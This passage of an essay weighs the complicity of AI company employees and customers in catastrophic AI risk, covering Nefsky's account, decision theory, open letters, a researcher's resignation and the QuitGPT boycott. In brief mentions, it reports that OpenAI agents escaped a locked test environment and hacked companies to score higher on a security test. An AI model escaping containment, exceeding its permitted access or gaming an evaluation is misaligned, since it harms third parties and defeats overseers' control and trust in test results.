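Kagan and Budolfson both assume that a contribution matters only if it might change the outcome. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that an act can help even if it won't make a difference. In her main example, also from Parfit, 10,000 thirsty men are in a desert, and 10,000 other people each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart, which will share it equally among the men. One pint gives each man an extra drop, too little to notice. But while it is uncertain whether enough people will give their water, each pint can be progress towards relieving the men's thirst.

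A person can contribute to a joint effort without making progress toward its goal. Nefsky imagines two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One passer-by has a $5 bill, another has a $10 bill and a third has only a quarter. Together, the two bills buy three bars. The quarter would add to the money in the machine but could not help to buy a bar, whatever the others did.

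Nefsky uses such cases against theories that appeal to participation, including Kutz's. If I ask why I should give up my pint of water when it won't make a difference, it doesn't help to say that I would be doing my part, because I want to know how my pint does any part of the job. If expressing solidarity is enough, I could hold up a supportive banner and keep my water. This is a serious objection to using Kutz's theory to decide whether to contribute, but a weaker one to his claim that people who have already joined in a wrong must answer for it.

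Nefsky's account also explains when a boycott is worth joining. If the number of subscribers who cancel might be large enough to change the company's plans, each cancellation can help, even though no single one will be decisive. But if the company has far more money than it needs and could not fail for lack of subscribers, a new subscription is more like the quarter.

Nefsky's account gives George no reason to refuse, so any reason he has must come from somewhere else. If a machine will fill the water cart completely whether or not anyone gives a pint, Nefsky has no clear intuition that people should still give their water. She puts George's case in the same category, because nothing he does can prevent the research.

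In *What is the point of helping?*, Fanciullo argues that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in some cases, and that any reason we have to act when we can't make a difference is not the one she identifies. It is hard to say what progress a pint has made if every man would have been just as thirsty without it. Nefsky's distinction is most useful when people don't know how many others will act, but that is also when Kagan can say that they might make a difference.

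### Choosing for everyone in the same position

Perhaps George should ask what everyone in his position should do, instead of asking about his own choice. This idea has a moral version, which comes from Immanuel Kant, and a version from decision theory, the study of rational choice.

Kant held that we should act only on principles that we could will everyone to follow. George's principle might be "I will do harmful work if someone else would do it anyway". If all chemists followed it, the laboratory could always find staff. Each chemist could truthfully say that another would have taken the job, but only because the others were using the same excuse. George wants fewer chemical weapons, so he can't consistently want everyone to follow this principle.

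The result depends on how we describe George's principle. "I will work on weapons only to slow the work down" holds up much better if everyone adopts it, because a laboratory full of such chemists would produce very little. Kantians therefore need to know George's real reason for taking the job, just as Gardner wanted to know the arms dealer's real reason for selling.

Kagan mentions a similar approach, rule consequentialism, which tells people to follow whichever rules would have the best results if everyone followed them. He sets it aside because it can condemn an act that does no harm. It can also recommend an act that does harm when other people ignore the rules. For example, if George refuses the job and nobody else does, the laboratory hires the keener chemist.

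The decision-theoretic version is about what other people will in fact do. If two copies of a computer program face the same choice, both will choose the same way, so each should choose as if it were deciding for both. In the 1980s, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that people who reason alike should cooperate for much the same reason. More recently, supporters of functional decision theory have proposed treating a decision as the output of a procedure that other people may also be using.

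In George's case, let *p* be the probability that if he refuses, every other candidate will refuse for the same reasons and leave the post empty. For simplicity, assume that *j* is zero. If he takes the job, the laboratory gets 6 units of research from him. If he refuses, it gets 10 × (1 − *p*) on average. When *p* is 5%, that comes to 9.5, so he would do better to take the job. Refusing produces less research only if *p* is above 40%. For a chemist who would work as hard as the rival, refusing produces less research whenever *p* is above zero.

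Critics think people's choices are too weakly linked for this to matter much. People choose jobs because of money, family, curiosity and their own views about the danger, and few ask what policy everyone like them should adopt. George's rival wants the job because he lacks George's scruples, so George's refusal is hardly evidence that the rival will refuse too. Causal decision theorists deny that the link would matter even if it were strong. George might be glad to learn that other chemists will refuse, but his refusal would not have caused theirs.

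Defenders can reply that the link only needs to hold among people who share George's worries. Suppose 15 of the 150 researchers on the training team think the release is reckless and tend to reason alike. Each should then consider what would happen if all 15 left, but this does not automatically favour leaving. The company would find 15 good researchers harder to replace than one, which is a reason to leave, but it would also lose the most cautious members of its team, which is a reason to stay.

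Researchers can also link their choices deliberately. They could agree to stop work if 50 of their colleagues do the same, and a famous researcher who resigns publicly may persuade others to follow. Because these choices influence each other, even a causal decision theorist can count those effects.

### What evidence could change

Some of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could investigate. If a team's work slows for a long time after someone leaves unexpectedly, that person was hard to replace. If an AI company cuts its training budget when subscriptions fall short of its forecast, its customers' choices directly affect its decisions.

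The effect of investing is simpler to work out than the effect of taking a job in one respect, because one investor's dollar buys as much computing as another's. In the formula for the effect of taking a job, *m* and *r* would therefore be equal, and the result would depend on *j*, the amount of money the company gains for each dollar an investor puts in. Comparing what similar companies raised after a large investor withdrew would help to estimate *j*.

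How much this evidence matters depends on which account of responsibility is right.

| Account | What the evidence could settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Only outcomes matter | How much each job, subscription or investment adds to the danger | How to weigh a tiny chance of making a terrible difference |
| Individual blame | Whether a person's own faults had any effect | Who made the decision to release |
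| Contributing to a wrong | How large a contribution was, and whether the company might have needed it | Whether the person had a good enough reason to help |
| Taking part in a joint project | Whether a person's help could have been of any use | Whether they meant to do their part |
| Duties of a role | Whether objecting or resigning would achieve anything | What the role requires |
| A place in a larger system | Who has enough power to change the system | How much each person must do |

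If economists found that *j* is close to zero for AI researchers, a researcher who trains models would have less reason to resign, since someone almost as good would soon replace them. But Kutz would hold them just as accountable for the release, and Gardner would still want to know why they stayed.

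## Employees: joining, staying, speaking out and leaving

Some people who think advanced AI might kill everyone work for the companies that build it, because they believe they can do more to prevent a catastrophe from the inside. Critics reply that almost everyone who works for an AI company helps it build dangerous systems sooner. Both sides agree that some jobs are easier to defend than others.

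### Training, safety and support

Researchers who make models more capable bear the most responsibility after the leaders, because they contribute a great deal to each release and their job is to make the model succeed. But their contributions vary with the work they do. A careers guide for people who worry about AI suggests that training ever larger models does more to hasten dangerous systems than turning finished models into products. Still, a popular product attracts investment, which helps pay for the next model.

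Safety researchers can more easily argue than other employees can that their work reduces the danger, which may justify the work even if it also makes them complicit. But the strength of this defence depends on the evidence that the work helps.

Support staff's share of responsibility is harder to judge. A recruiter who persuades ten talented researchers a year to join the invented company may speed up its next model more than any one of them. Recruiters also have to present the company's goals to candidates as worth pursuing, so by Lawson's rule they are closer to the centre of the project than a payroll clerk, who does much the same job at any company. The careers guide lists sales, fundraising and human resources among the jobs that mainly help the company grow and so speed up AI.

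Policy staff can raise or lower the risk. A lobbyist who wins support for an inspector with the power to stop releases may do more for safety than most safety researchers. A lobbyist who thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10% but tells legislators it is negligible misleads people who could prevent it.

### Why a worried person might join

In November 2025, a philosopher who had spent years studying whether AI might destroy humanity announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. He joined despite accepting much of the case against the company. He put the chance of AI destroying humanity's future at 10% or more, and thought Anthropic might be the cause. In his view, no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and none has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He didn't think medical or economic benefits could justify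 building it yet. He thought the only reason that might justify a company in trying was that someone else would otherwise do it.

He still thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm. A leading AI company can test the most capable models for dangerous behaviour, publish the results and call for regulation with unusual credibility. He expected Anthropic to do more of this than its rivals, and felt worse about the future when he imagined the industry without it. But he acknowledged that this comparison depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might be working for governments or independent research groups, and others for a less careful company.

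He also argued that someone can do good work at a company that does harm overall. By default, a new employee makes a company better at whatever it already does. People who join a harmful company therefore need a reason to think their own work is an exception. A safety researcher may have such a reason, but a payroll clerk will struggle to find one.

The careers guide, which drew on three surveys of people with relevant expertise, also concluded that whether to work at an AI company depends on the job, the company and the person. It recommended some safety jobs because researchers inside these companies can study stronger models and use more computing power. It described the companies as among the best places to learn about AI. But it advised people to reconsider regularly whether their work was harmful, and to be willing to leave if it was.

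### Why critics say no

One critic says he always advises software engineers not to work for a leading AI company. He argues that these companies are under so much pressure to build more capable models that they will use safety research to do so whenever they can. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make models follow people's intentions, but it also made chatbots much easier to sell.

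He also doubts that insiders can change a company's direction. New employees have little influence, and those who gain some have to limit how often they object in order to keep it. He thinks this has already happened at OpenAI, where many of the staff who cared most about safety eventually left.

Defenders of working at AI companies can reply that someone has to develop safety techniques. Even a long pause in AI development would be useful mainly because it gave researchers time to learn how to build AI safely, and much of that research needs access to the most capable models. Critics could agree but say that independent groups should do this research. That seems right for work these groups can do with the models available to them, but less convincing for problems that appear only in unreleased models, such as the model that helped to hack the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

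Some critics want the public to stigmatise AI work, so that talented people find it embarrassing to join these companies. Stigma doesn't require a new law, and companies would have to pay more to recruit people despite it. But it would probably most affect people who already have doubts, and might leave the companies with staff who care less about the danger. It could also make employees defensive, which was one of Young's reasons for avoiding blame. These drawbacks would be smaller if critics reserved the stigma for jobs that make models more capable.

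### Could safety work raise the risk?

Better safeguards may make leaders more willing to release a model. Suppose the invented company's model would have a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe if released without safeguards and a 2% chance if released with them. If the leaders would certainly release the model with safeguards, the overall risk is 2%. If there is only a 50% chance that they would release it without safeguards, the overall risk in that case is 1.5%. The safety researcher's work would then increase the risk of a catastrophe, even though it made the model safer. The work reduces the risk only if the leaders were more than two-thirds likely to release the model without it.

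Some philosophers argue more generally that safeguards could make an AI failure worse by postponing it until the system is more powerful. They assume that every AI system fails eventually and that more powerful systems do more damage when they fail. For example, a weak system that failed early might kill 1,000 people and frighten governments into stopping AI development, whereas a system that worked well for ten more years might kill everyone.

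The argument is weaker if safeguards might prevent failure altogether. Still, if an early disaster that killed 1,000 people would certainly end the danger, even safeguards with a 99% chance of success would be the worse choice, because the remaining 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. But governments might not stop AI development after such a disaster. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they would let it continue and that a later system would kill everyone. Safeguards would then be the better choice if they had more than a 50% chance of success.

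The Hugging Face incident is some evidence of how people react to a small failure. OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies to score higher on a security test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its training. Nolan reports that by August 28 the company was training a new model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Nobody died, so a deadly accident might well produce a stronger reaction. But it would be unwise for safety researchers to stop work in the hope that a small disaster will end AI development.

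### When staff act together

Employees often have little influence individually but can have a great deal when they act together. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days.

The revolt suggests that staff can overturn a decision, but it is weaker evidence that they would stop a dangerous release. The employees were demanding the return of a popular chief executive, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many also stood to gain from a planned sale of employees' shares, which his dismissal had put in doubt. Staff who threatened to leave over safety would probably be acting against their financial interests.

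In July 2026, more than a thousand people at competing companies signed a much more cautious letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve too quickly for people to understand or control. They noted that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

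The letter had 1,324 signatories by August 2, according to Willison (2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz) includes a count from the first evening that shows how support varied between the three companies with the most signatories.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Staff, according to LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
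| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares are much lower than in the 2023 revolt, but they probably understate researchers' support. The staff totals include people in every kind of job, and Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

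Support from so many leaders made the letter harder for governments to dismiss, but it also meant the letter put little pressure on the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, called the letter progress but thought it understated the danger. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of destroying civilisation, the authorities would close it immediately.

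Even a cautious letter can show employees that colleagues share their concerns. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed one partly to help establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Earlier in 2026, Google and OpenAI staff gave a similar reason for a letter about military AI, quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They thought the government was trying to divide the companies, and that this could work only if nobody knew where the others stood. If 50 researchers would each refuse to train a dangerous model provided the others did too, they first need to know that the others are willing.

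Signing was probably safer than most kinds of protest, because the employers agreed with the letter. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 people on the list were anonymous when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied it on the first day. Some may have worried about their careers or wanted to avoid publicity.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced on X on September 8, 2026, that he was resigning after three years helping to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, because neither company was "acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing because they trusted no other company to get there first. He asked other researchers whether they should keep working quietly because "it's happening anyway" or demand different conditions.

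Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares. This makes it hard to accuse him of warning about AI for money. Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly supported much of what he wrote.

The main criticism of Coxon was that he gave no specifics. According to Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, he didn't identify a dangerous project, publish any emails, name a leader who should step down or propose a law. The journalist Taylor Lorenz thought such a vague warning would spread fear and lead to bad policy. Another journalist, Ian Krietzberg, said Coxon was not really a whistleblower, because he had revealed nothing secret about either company.

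Krietzberg is right about that, but Coxon didn't need secrets to make his main point. He objected to the race itself, which the companies conduct in public and whose dangers their own leaders describe. Secret evidence matters much more when someone accuses a company of breaking its own rules. Specifics would still have helped legislators decide what to do, although publishing internal documents might have exposed him to a lawsuit. Forlini also credits him for giving up his shares, and suggests that a general statement may make it easier for colleagues to speak without having to prove anything.

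Jacob Coxon's resignation post had more than 150 million views within two days. It led three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). A month later, he was due to testify to the New York City Council alongside representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The council was considering a package of AI safety bills.

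Anthropic could presumably hire someone else to do Coxon's technical work, so his resignation probably affected its research much less than it affected public debate. Few people who leave will get as much attention. It helped that the hacks had already alarmed people and that colleagues confirmed he was describing their real beliefs. Their support shows that some senior staff can criticise the race in public without first resigning.

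### What the companies did next

A week after the July letter, the leading AI companies agreed at the White House to let the government review their most advanced models. Fortune (2026) reported that the arrangement was voluntary and that the government did not plan to publish it. Officials had been working on it since June, so the letter can't have started that work.

The companies also slowed some of their work while they investigated how their models had misbehaved. Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that they paused some evaluations to add more monitoring. Nolan attributes the pauses in training partly to the letter, but the hacks alone would have given the companies a strong reason to pause, so it is hard to say how much the signatories achieved.

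On September 12, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must pace the development of AI. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours. Altman also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements would look like an attempt to get rules that favoured them.

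In October, International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reported that researchers still wanted a bigger say on safety. Later that month, Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access similar to an employee's and could publish reports that the company could not veto. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in November. These arrangements make it easier to check what the companies do, but do not by themselves slow the companies down.

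Amodei published a second essay on pacing at the end of November. Its proposals include compulsory testing and a speed limit to stop AI from fully automating its own improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). But Amodei still thought a pause was neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues instead for pausing AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an agreement with China.

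By December, the leaders of the largest companies had publicly accepted that they might need to slow down, and had let more outsiders in. They had not agreed on when to slow down, to what speed, or how to enforce it. An employee who stayed in July because the leaders might change course now had some evidence that they might, though most of it was what the leaders had said.

### Shares that lose value if the company slows down

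AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which may fall in value if the company delays a model. Suppose the safety researcher at the invented company owns $2 million of shares, and a year's delay would cut the share price by 20%. If the researcher recommended the delay and the company agreed, the researcher would lose $400,000.

When the philosopher announced his move to Anthropic, one critic asked why he would accept shares at all. The critic thought anyone who judges whether a model is safe should make sure they won't lose a fortune by concluding that it isn't. An Anthropic employee replied that they hadn't noticed money affecting them when they argued for costly safety measures, and that friendships, status and a secure job were more likely to distort their judgment. Others pointed out that people are often unaware of what influences them. That seems right, and if friendships and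 status distort judgment too, it is better not to add money as another source of bias.

The philosopher agreed that the conflict of interest was real but accepted the shares for the time being. He wanted to give some of the money away, and he also valued the freedom and security it would bring him and his family. He said he would reconsider once he knew how much influence he had over decisions.

Giving the shares to charity does not remove the conflict. According to an employee in the same discussion, Anthropic matches donations by relatively early staff three to one, on up to half of their shares. If the match rises and falls with the value of the donated shares, a $100,000 fall in that value would cost charities $400,000. A generous employee might find the charities' loss harder to ignore than a personal one.

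Companies could instead pay safety staff the same total amount in cash. If safety researchers refused their shares without being compensated, they would earn far less than colleagues who make models more capable, and some good candidates might choose that work instead. Cash would not protect a researcher who fears losing their salary, but it would keep them from losing money every time they recommended a delay. Companies could also let people without shares make the final judgment, as Saunders recommends for some of the decision-makers.

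Owning shares may also make a researcher's warning more convincing to colleagues, since the researcher can honestly say "this will cost me money too". But people outside the company can't easily tell which statements serve its interests, so they have more reason to trust someone who owns no shares.

### Contracts, visas and whistleblower law

Employees' contracts may also make it hard for them to speak out or leave. OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed, until a public outcry led it to end the practice in May 2024. The next month, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for protection from retaliation. They said broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's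 *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

A new employee can sometimes negotiate better terms. Before joining Anthropic, a philosopher agreed with the company that he would need its approval only for what he wrote about his own work there. He could write freely about everything else if he made clear that he spoke for himself. A well-known writer can ask for this more easily than a junior engineer can, but the example shows that an AI company can accept such terms.

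Visas limit choice more severely. In the United States, someone on an H-1B work visa who leaves a job usually has up to 60 days to find another employer to sponsor them, change their immigration status or leave the country. An engineer on this visa with children at a local school is much less free to resign than a colleague with citizenship and savings. On Narveson's view and by Lepora and Goodin's formula, the engineer bears less responsibility for staying.

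Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has given some AI staff more protection. It bans developers of the most advanced models from punishing or silencing an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, and can report it to California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways, such as an AI escaping its developer's control. The largest developers must also let staff report such dangers anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on their report.

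These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. At the invented company, the safety researcher would qualify, and the report with the 2% estimate might count as reasonable cause. The researcher who trains models probably would not qualify, despite reading the same report. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, but a reckless release may not break any law.

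SB 53 also wouldn't protect a post like Coxon's, because it covers reports to officials and people inside the company but not public statements. This distinction makes sense because an official can investigate a secret without publishing it, while a public post might help someone copy a dangerous technique. But the law gives staff little help if officials read a report and do nothing.

The critic who advises engineers to stay away raises another problem for would-be whistleblowers, who may never see the crucial evidence. Senior staff are the most likely to see it, and a company may keep it from anyone who has already complained. An employee may also wait for unmistakable proof that never comes. These are reasons for staff to report doubts early, while the law gives them a place to do so.

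### What staying requires

If only outcomes mattered, employees should stay for as long as they expect to do more good at the company than anywhere else. A safety researcher would have to compare the job with work at an independent research group or a government agency, and account for the chance that their safeguards make a reckless release more likely. A recruiter who is worried about AI would usually find that leaving would do more good.

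An individualist would ask less of employees, because individualists hold people responsible only for their own faults. On this view, staff who stay should do honest work and refuse orders to hide test results or mislead regulators. They would have to leave only if keeping the job required them to do something wrong themselves.

Gardner would want each person to justify what they contribute. Staff who stay to reduce the danger should therefore be able to say what their work has changed, for example a test that delayed a launch or a safeguard the company would not otherwise have built. Someone who has no such example after several years, and no particular reason to expect one soon, can no longer justify their work well by saying that it reduces the danger.

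On Kutz's view, an employee who stays for a good reason is still a participant and has to answer for what the company does, including decisions they opposed. They can do so partly by objecting openly and by helping to repair any harm. But it would be strange to keep taking part in a project they would be ashamed to answer for. Anyone who is already ashamed to answer for the company's releases should stop helping to produce them, even if a replacement is waiting.

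People also have duties because of their roles. The safety researcher must report the danger accurately to those who can act on it, and should tell the authorities if the leaders suppress the report. Pauer-Studer's argument gives the researcher a reason to ask the leaders to state in writing what test result would stop a release.

Young would expect staff to organise, for instance by agreeing that none of them will train a model that has failed its safety tests. She would not necessarily expect them to leave, and leaving would not end their duty to help change the system. Someone who quietly moves to a bank has stopped contributing to the danger but has not yet helped reduce it. Coxon, by contrast, kept trying to influence other researchers and legislators after he resigned.

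These demands are hardest to meet for someone who makes models more capable and believes that the releases are wrong. Unlike the safety researcher, who can point to a reduction in risk, this person increases it through their daily work. They might stay for a few months to finish organising a joint refusal to work, or because they have strong evidence that a more reckless replacement would do greater harm. A general hope of becoming influential one day is a much weaker reason, because they add to the danger while they wait.

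Anyone who stays should decide in advance what would make them leave, since it is easy to find reasons to tolerate each new risk after it arrives. Amodei's second essay says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That is a serious commitment, but it does not specify what evidence would make the company stop. Staff could ask the company to name a test result that would, and resign if it gets that result and carries on.

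Even people who should leave may need time to do it. An engineer whose visa depends on the job has a good excuse for staying while they look for another sponsor, but not for turning down a suitable offer because their shares are about to vest.

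## Users and customers

Whether customers share responsibility for an AI company's risky decision depends on what they give the company and how easily they could withhold it. A subscriber can cancel in a few minutes without risking a salary, a visa or valuable shares.

### What customers give

Free users give a company conversations that it can often use to train later models, unless they opt out. They may also see advertisements, and they add to the usage figures the company shows investors. Subscribers also pay a monthly fee. Businesses and governments pay far more each, and when a large bank or defence ministry buys a model, other buyers may be more willing to trust it.

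In February 2026, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Kowalski (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans* that OpenAI's December figure of 100 million includes business plans. That figure is about 70% higher than February's total for consumer subscribers and business users combined. Comparing it with consumer subscribers alone would wrongly suggest that the number had doubled.

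People who disapprove of an AI company may make it money by using the free version, even if they hope to cost it money in computing power. Suppose a free user's questions cost the company $10 a year and the advertisements they see bring in $4. If there is also a 2% chance that they will become a subscriber who brings in $400 of profit, that chance is worth $8, and the company gains $2 on average. A user who blocks the advertisements and will never subscribe costs the company $10, but still makes the product look more popular.

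OpenAI seems to think free users are worth having. In August, when only about 5% of users paid, it removed the limit on free text chats and gave free users a better default model, according to Sina's *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗？* (2026). So a critic who uses the free version probably helps the company slightly, unless they take care not to.

### What customers can know and refuse

A free user who wants a recipe has little reason to study AI risk. Jacob Coxon's warning reached so many people that subscribers who follow the news can no longer easily say they didn't know anyone was worried, but they can't tell whether a particular release is reckless. A large business can ask the company for its safety reports and pay experts to read them before it signs a contract.

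People disagree about how easy it is to stop using ChatGPT. In *Quit ChatGPT* (2026), the historian Rutger Bregman wrote that cancelling takes ten seconds and that the alternatives are just as good. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* describes quitting as a real inconvenience for people who rely on the product at work and at home. Both can be right, because a student who asks an occasional question loses much less than someone who has built a business around the tool.

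KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) concludes that people can cancel ChatGPT but can't avoid the AI used by their search engine, bank and phone.

Some people use a chatbot because their employer or school requires it, and they could lose their job or fail a course if they refuse. They bear little or no responsibility for using it, though they can ask for an alternative. Most of the responsibility lies with whoever chose the product. An official who picks a chatbot for 50,000 students makes a much larger decision than any one student could.

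### The QuitGPT campaign

The best evidence of what happens when users try to leave together comes from QuitGPT, a campaign that began in January 2026. Its organisers described themselves as democracy activists worried about authoritarianism in the United States. They asked people to cancel their subscriptions, stop using ChatGPT and spread the word.

The organisers started the boycott because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. They also objected that the US immigration agency ICE screened job applicants with a tool built on an OpenAI model, and that OpenAI was helping to finance a political fund that attacked supporters of AI regulation. They promised to end the boycott if OpenAI's executives stopped donating to Trump, the Republicans and the second fund. They called OpenAI's leaders reckless, but catastrophic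 risk was not among their main complaints.

The campaign grew much faster after a dispute over military contracts. Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* reports that Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and that OpenAI reached an agreement within hours. OpenAI's contract allowed the military to use its models for "all lawful purposes". According to Outlook Business' *'Cancel ChatGPT' Movement*, OpenAI said the agreement still ruled out using them for mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions, such as in social credit systems. Many users did not believe these limits would hold.

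The campaign counted supporters rather than cancellations. Its total rose from 700,000 in February, the figure given by Futurism, to 1.5 million around the start of March, 2.5 million a few days later and four million by June. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that the 2.5 million included people who had only promised to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott. The four million also drew on app usage data, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. An early count of signed pledges, which covered only people who said they had cancelled or would cancel, was just over 17,000, according to TechRadar.

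Alberto reports in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as usual after the Pentagon deal. But deleting the app does not cancel a subscription, and most of those who left were free users.

ChatGPT kept growing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) found that people in every age group sent more messages in the first quarter, although a quarterly total could hide a short dip in March. ChatGPT passed a billion users by August. OpenAI had hoped to reach that number by early 2026, and The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) attributes the delay to competition. By December, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users.

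OpenAI's revenue also grew, from an annual rate of just over $20 billion in late 2025 to about $50 billion. News reports in September had put it near $70 billion, but Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that this figure included money that OpenAI's sales partners keep. ChatGPT might have grown faster without the boycott, but any effect was small compared with the growth.

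### What the lost subscriptions were worth

We estimate that the boycott could have cost OpenAI at most $600 million a year, or 1.2% of $50 billion. This assumes that all 2.5 million people cancelled a $20 monthly subscription. The table compares this with other assumptions, all at $20 a month, although OpenAI sells cheaper and more expensive plans.

| Who cancelled | Subscriptions lost | Revenue lost in a year | Share of $50 billion |
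|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 17,000 who signed pledges | 17,000 | $4 million | 0.008% |
| 2.5 million typical users, of whom one in twelve paid | 208,000 | $50 million | 0.1% |
| 2.5 million subscribers | 2.5 million | $600 million | 1.2% |
| Four million subscribers | 4 million | $960 million | 1.9% |

The second row is probably closer to the truth than the third, because the campaign also appealed to free users and counted people who had not cancelled anything. In March, Alberto considered a larger hypothetical loss of ten million users, 5% of whom paid. That would have cost OpenAI $120 million a year, or 0.4% of the $30 billion it aimed to earn in 2026.

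Bregman thought OpenAI was unusually vulnerable because it was losing money and investors were watching its subscriber numbers. OpenAI now expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, but it has $130 billion on its balance sheet (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). An extra loss of $600 million would not force it to change its plans. Losing subscribers could more plausibly influence OpenAI through its investors. OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round in December, and Forlini suggests slowing revenue growth may be one reason.

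The boycott also looks small next to that slowdown. OpenAI's revenue rate did not grow in October or November, and ended about 20% below what the company had expected. If it had expected about $62.5 billion, the shortfall was $12.5 billion a year, equivalent to 52 million subscriptions at $20 a month. Forlini reports that the poor reception of GPT-6.2 was at least partly to blame. Customers can therefore put real pressure on an AI company, but so far they seem to have done so mainly by looking for a better product.

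### Moving to a rival

Many people who left ChatGPT moved to Claude, which became the most popular free app in Apple's US store. QuitGPT had recommended Claude, along with Google's Gemini and some smaller services that promise more privacy. Whether moving to Claude makes someone less complicit depends on what they objected to.

The effect of moving $20 from OpenAI to Anthropic depended on the user's objection. Users who objected to Brockman's donations stopped paying the company whose president made them. Those who objected to military AI achieved less, because Anthropic already had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and had refused only some uses of its models. Those who objected to the race towards superintelligence were still paying one of the leading competitors.

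Such a move could still reduce the danger if the new company is more careful and the money makes it more likely to lead. It could also show other companies that caution attracts customers. But Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in the AI Safety Index doesn't measure how much safer the world would be if Anthropic won, and OpenAI might respond to losing customers by hurrying. Gardner would ask the subscriber to justify the new payment in the same way as the old one. A subscriber who has compared the companies could reasonably answer, "I chose the most careful company I could find," but someone who thinks every leading company is reckless could not give that answer.

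The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a boycott of all generative AI companies in September, the day after Coxon resigned. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) argues that the companies are doing something dangerous without public consent and have no serious plan for controlling it. Marcus thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone, but he fears engineered diseases, wars that start with disinformation and attacks on critical infrastructure. He would end the boycott once the companies could make their systems trustworthy.

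This boycott fits the danger much better than QuitGPT did, but it would be harder to organise. Bregman argues that successful boycotts are narrow and easy, like the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955, in which Black residents refused to use one city's buses for 381 days. People who gave up ChatGPT could switch to a similar chatbot, but those who follow Marcus have to give up the best chatbots altogether.

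### Is ordinary use innocent?

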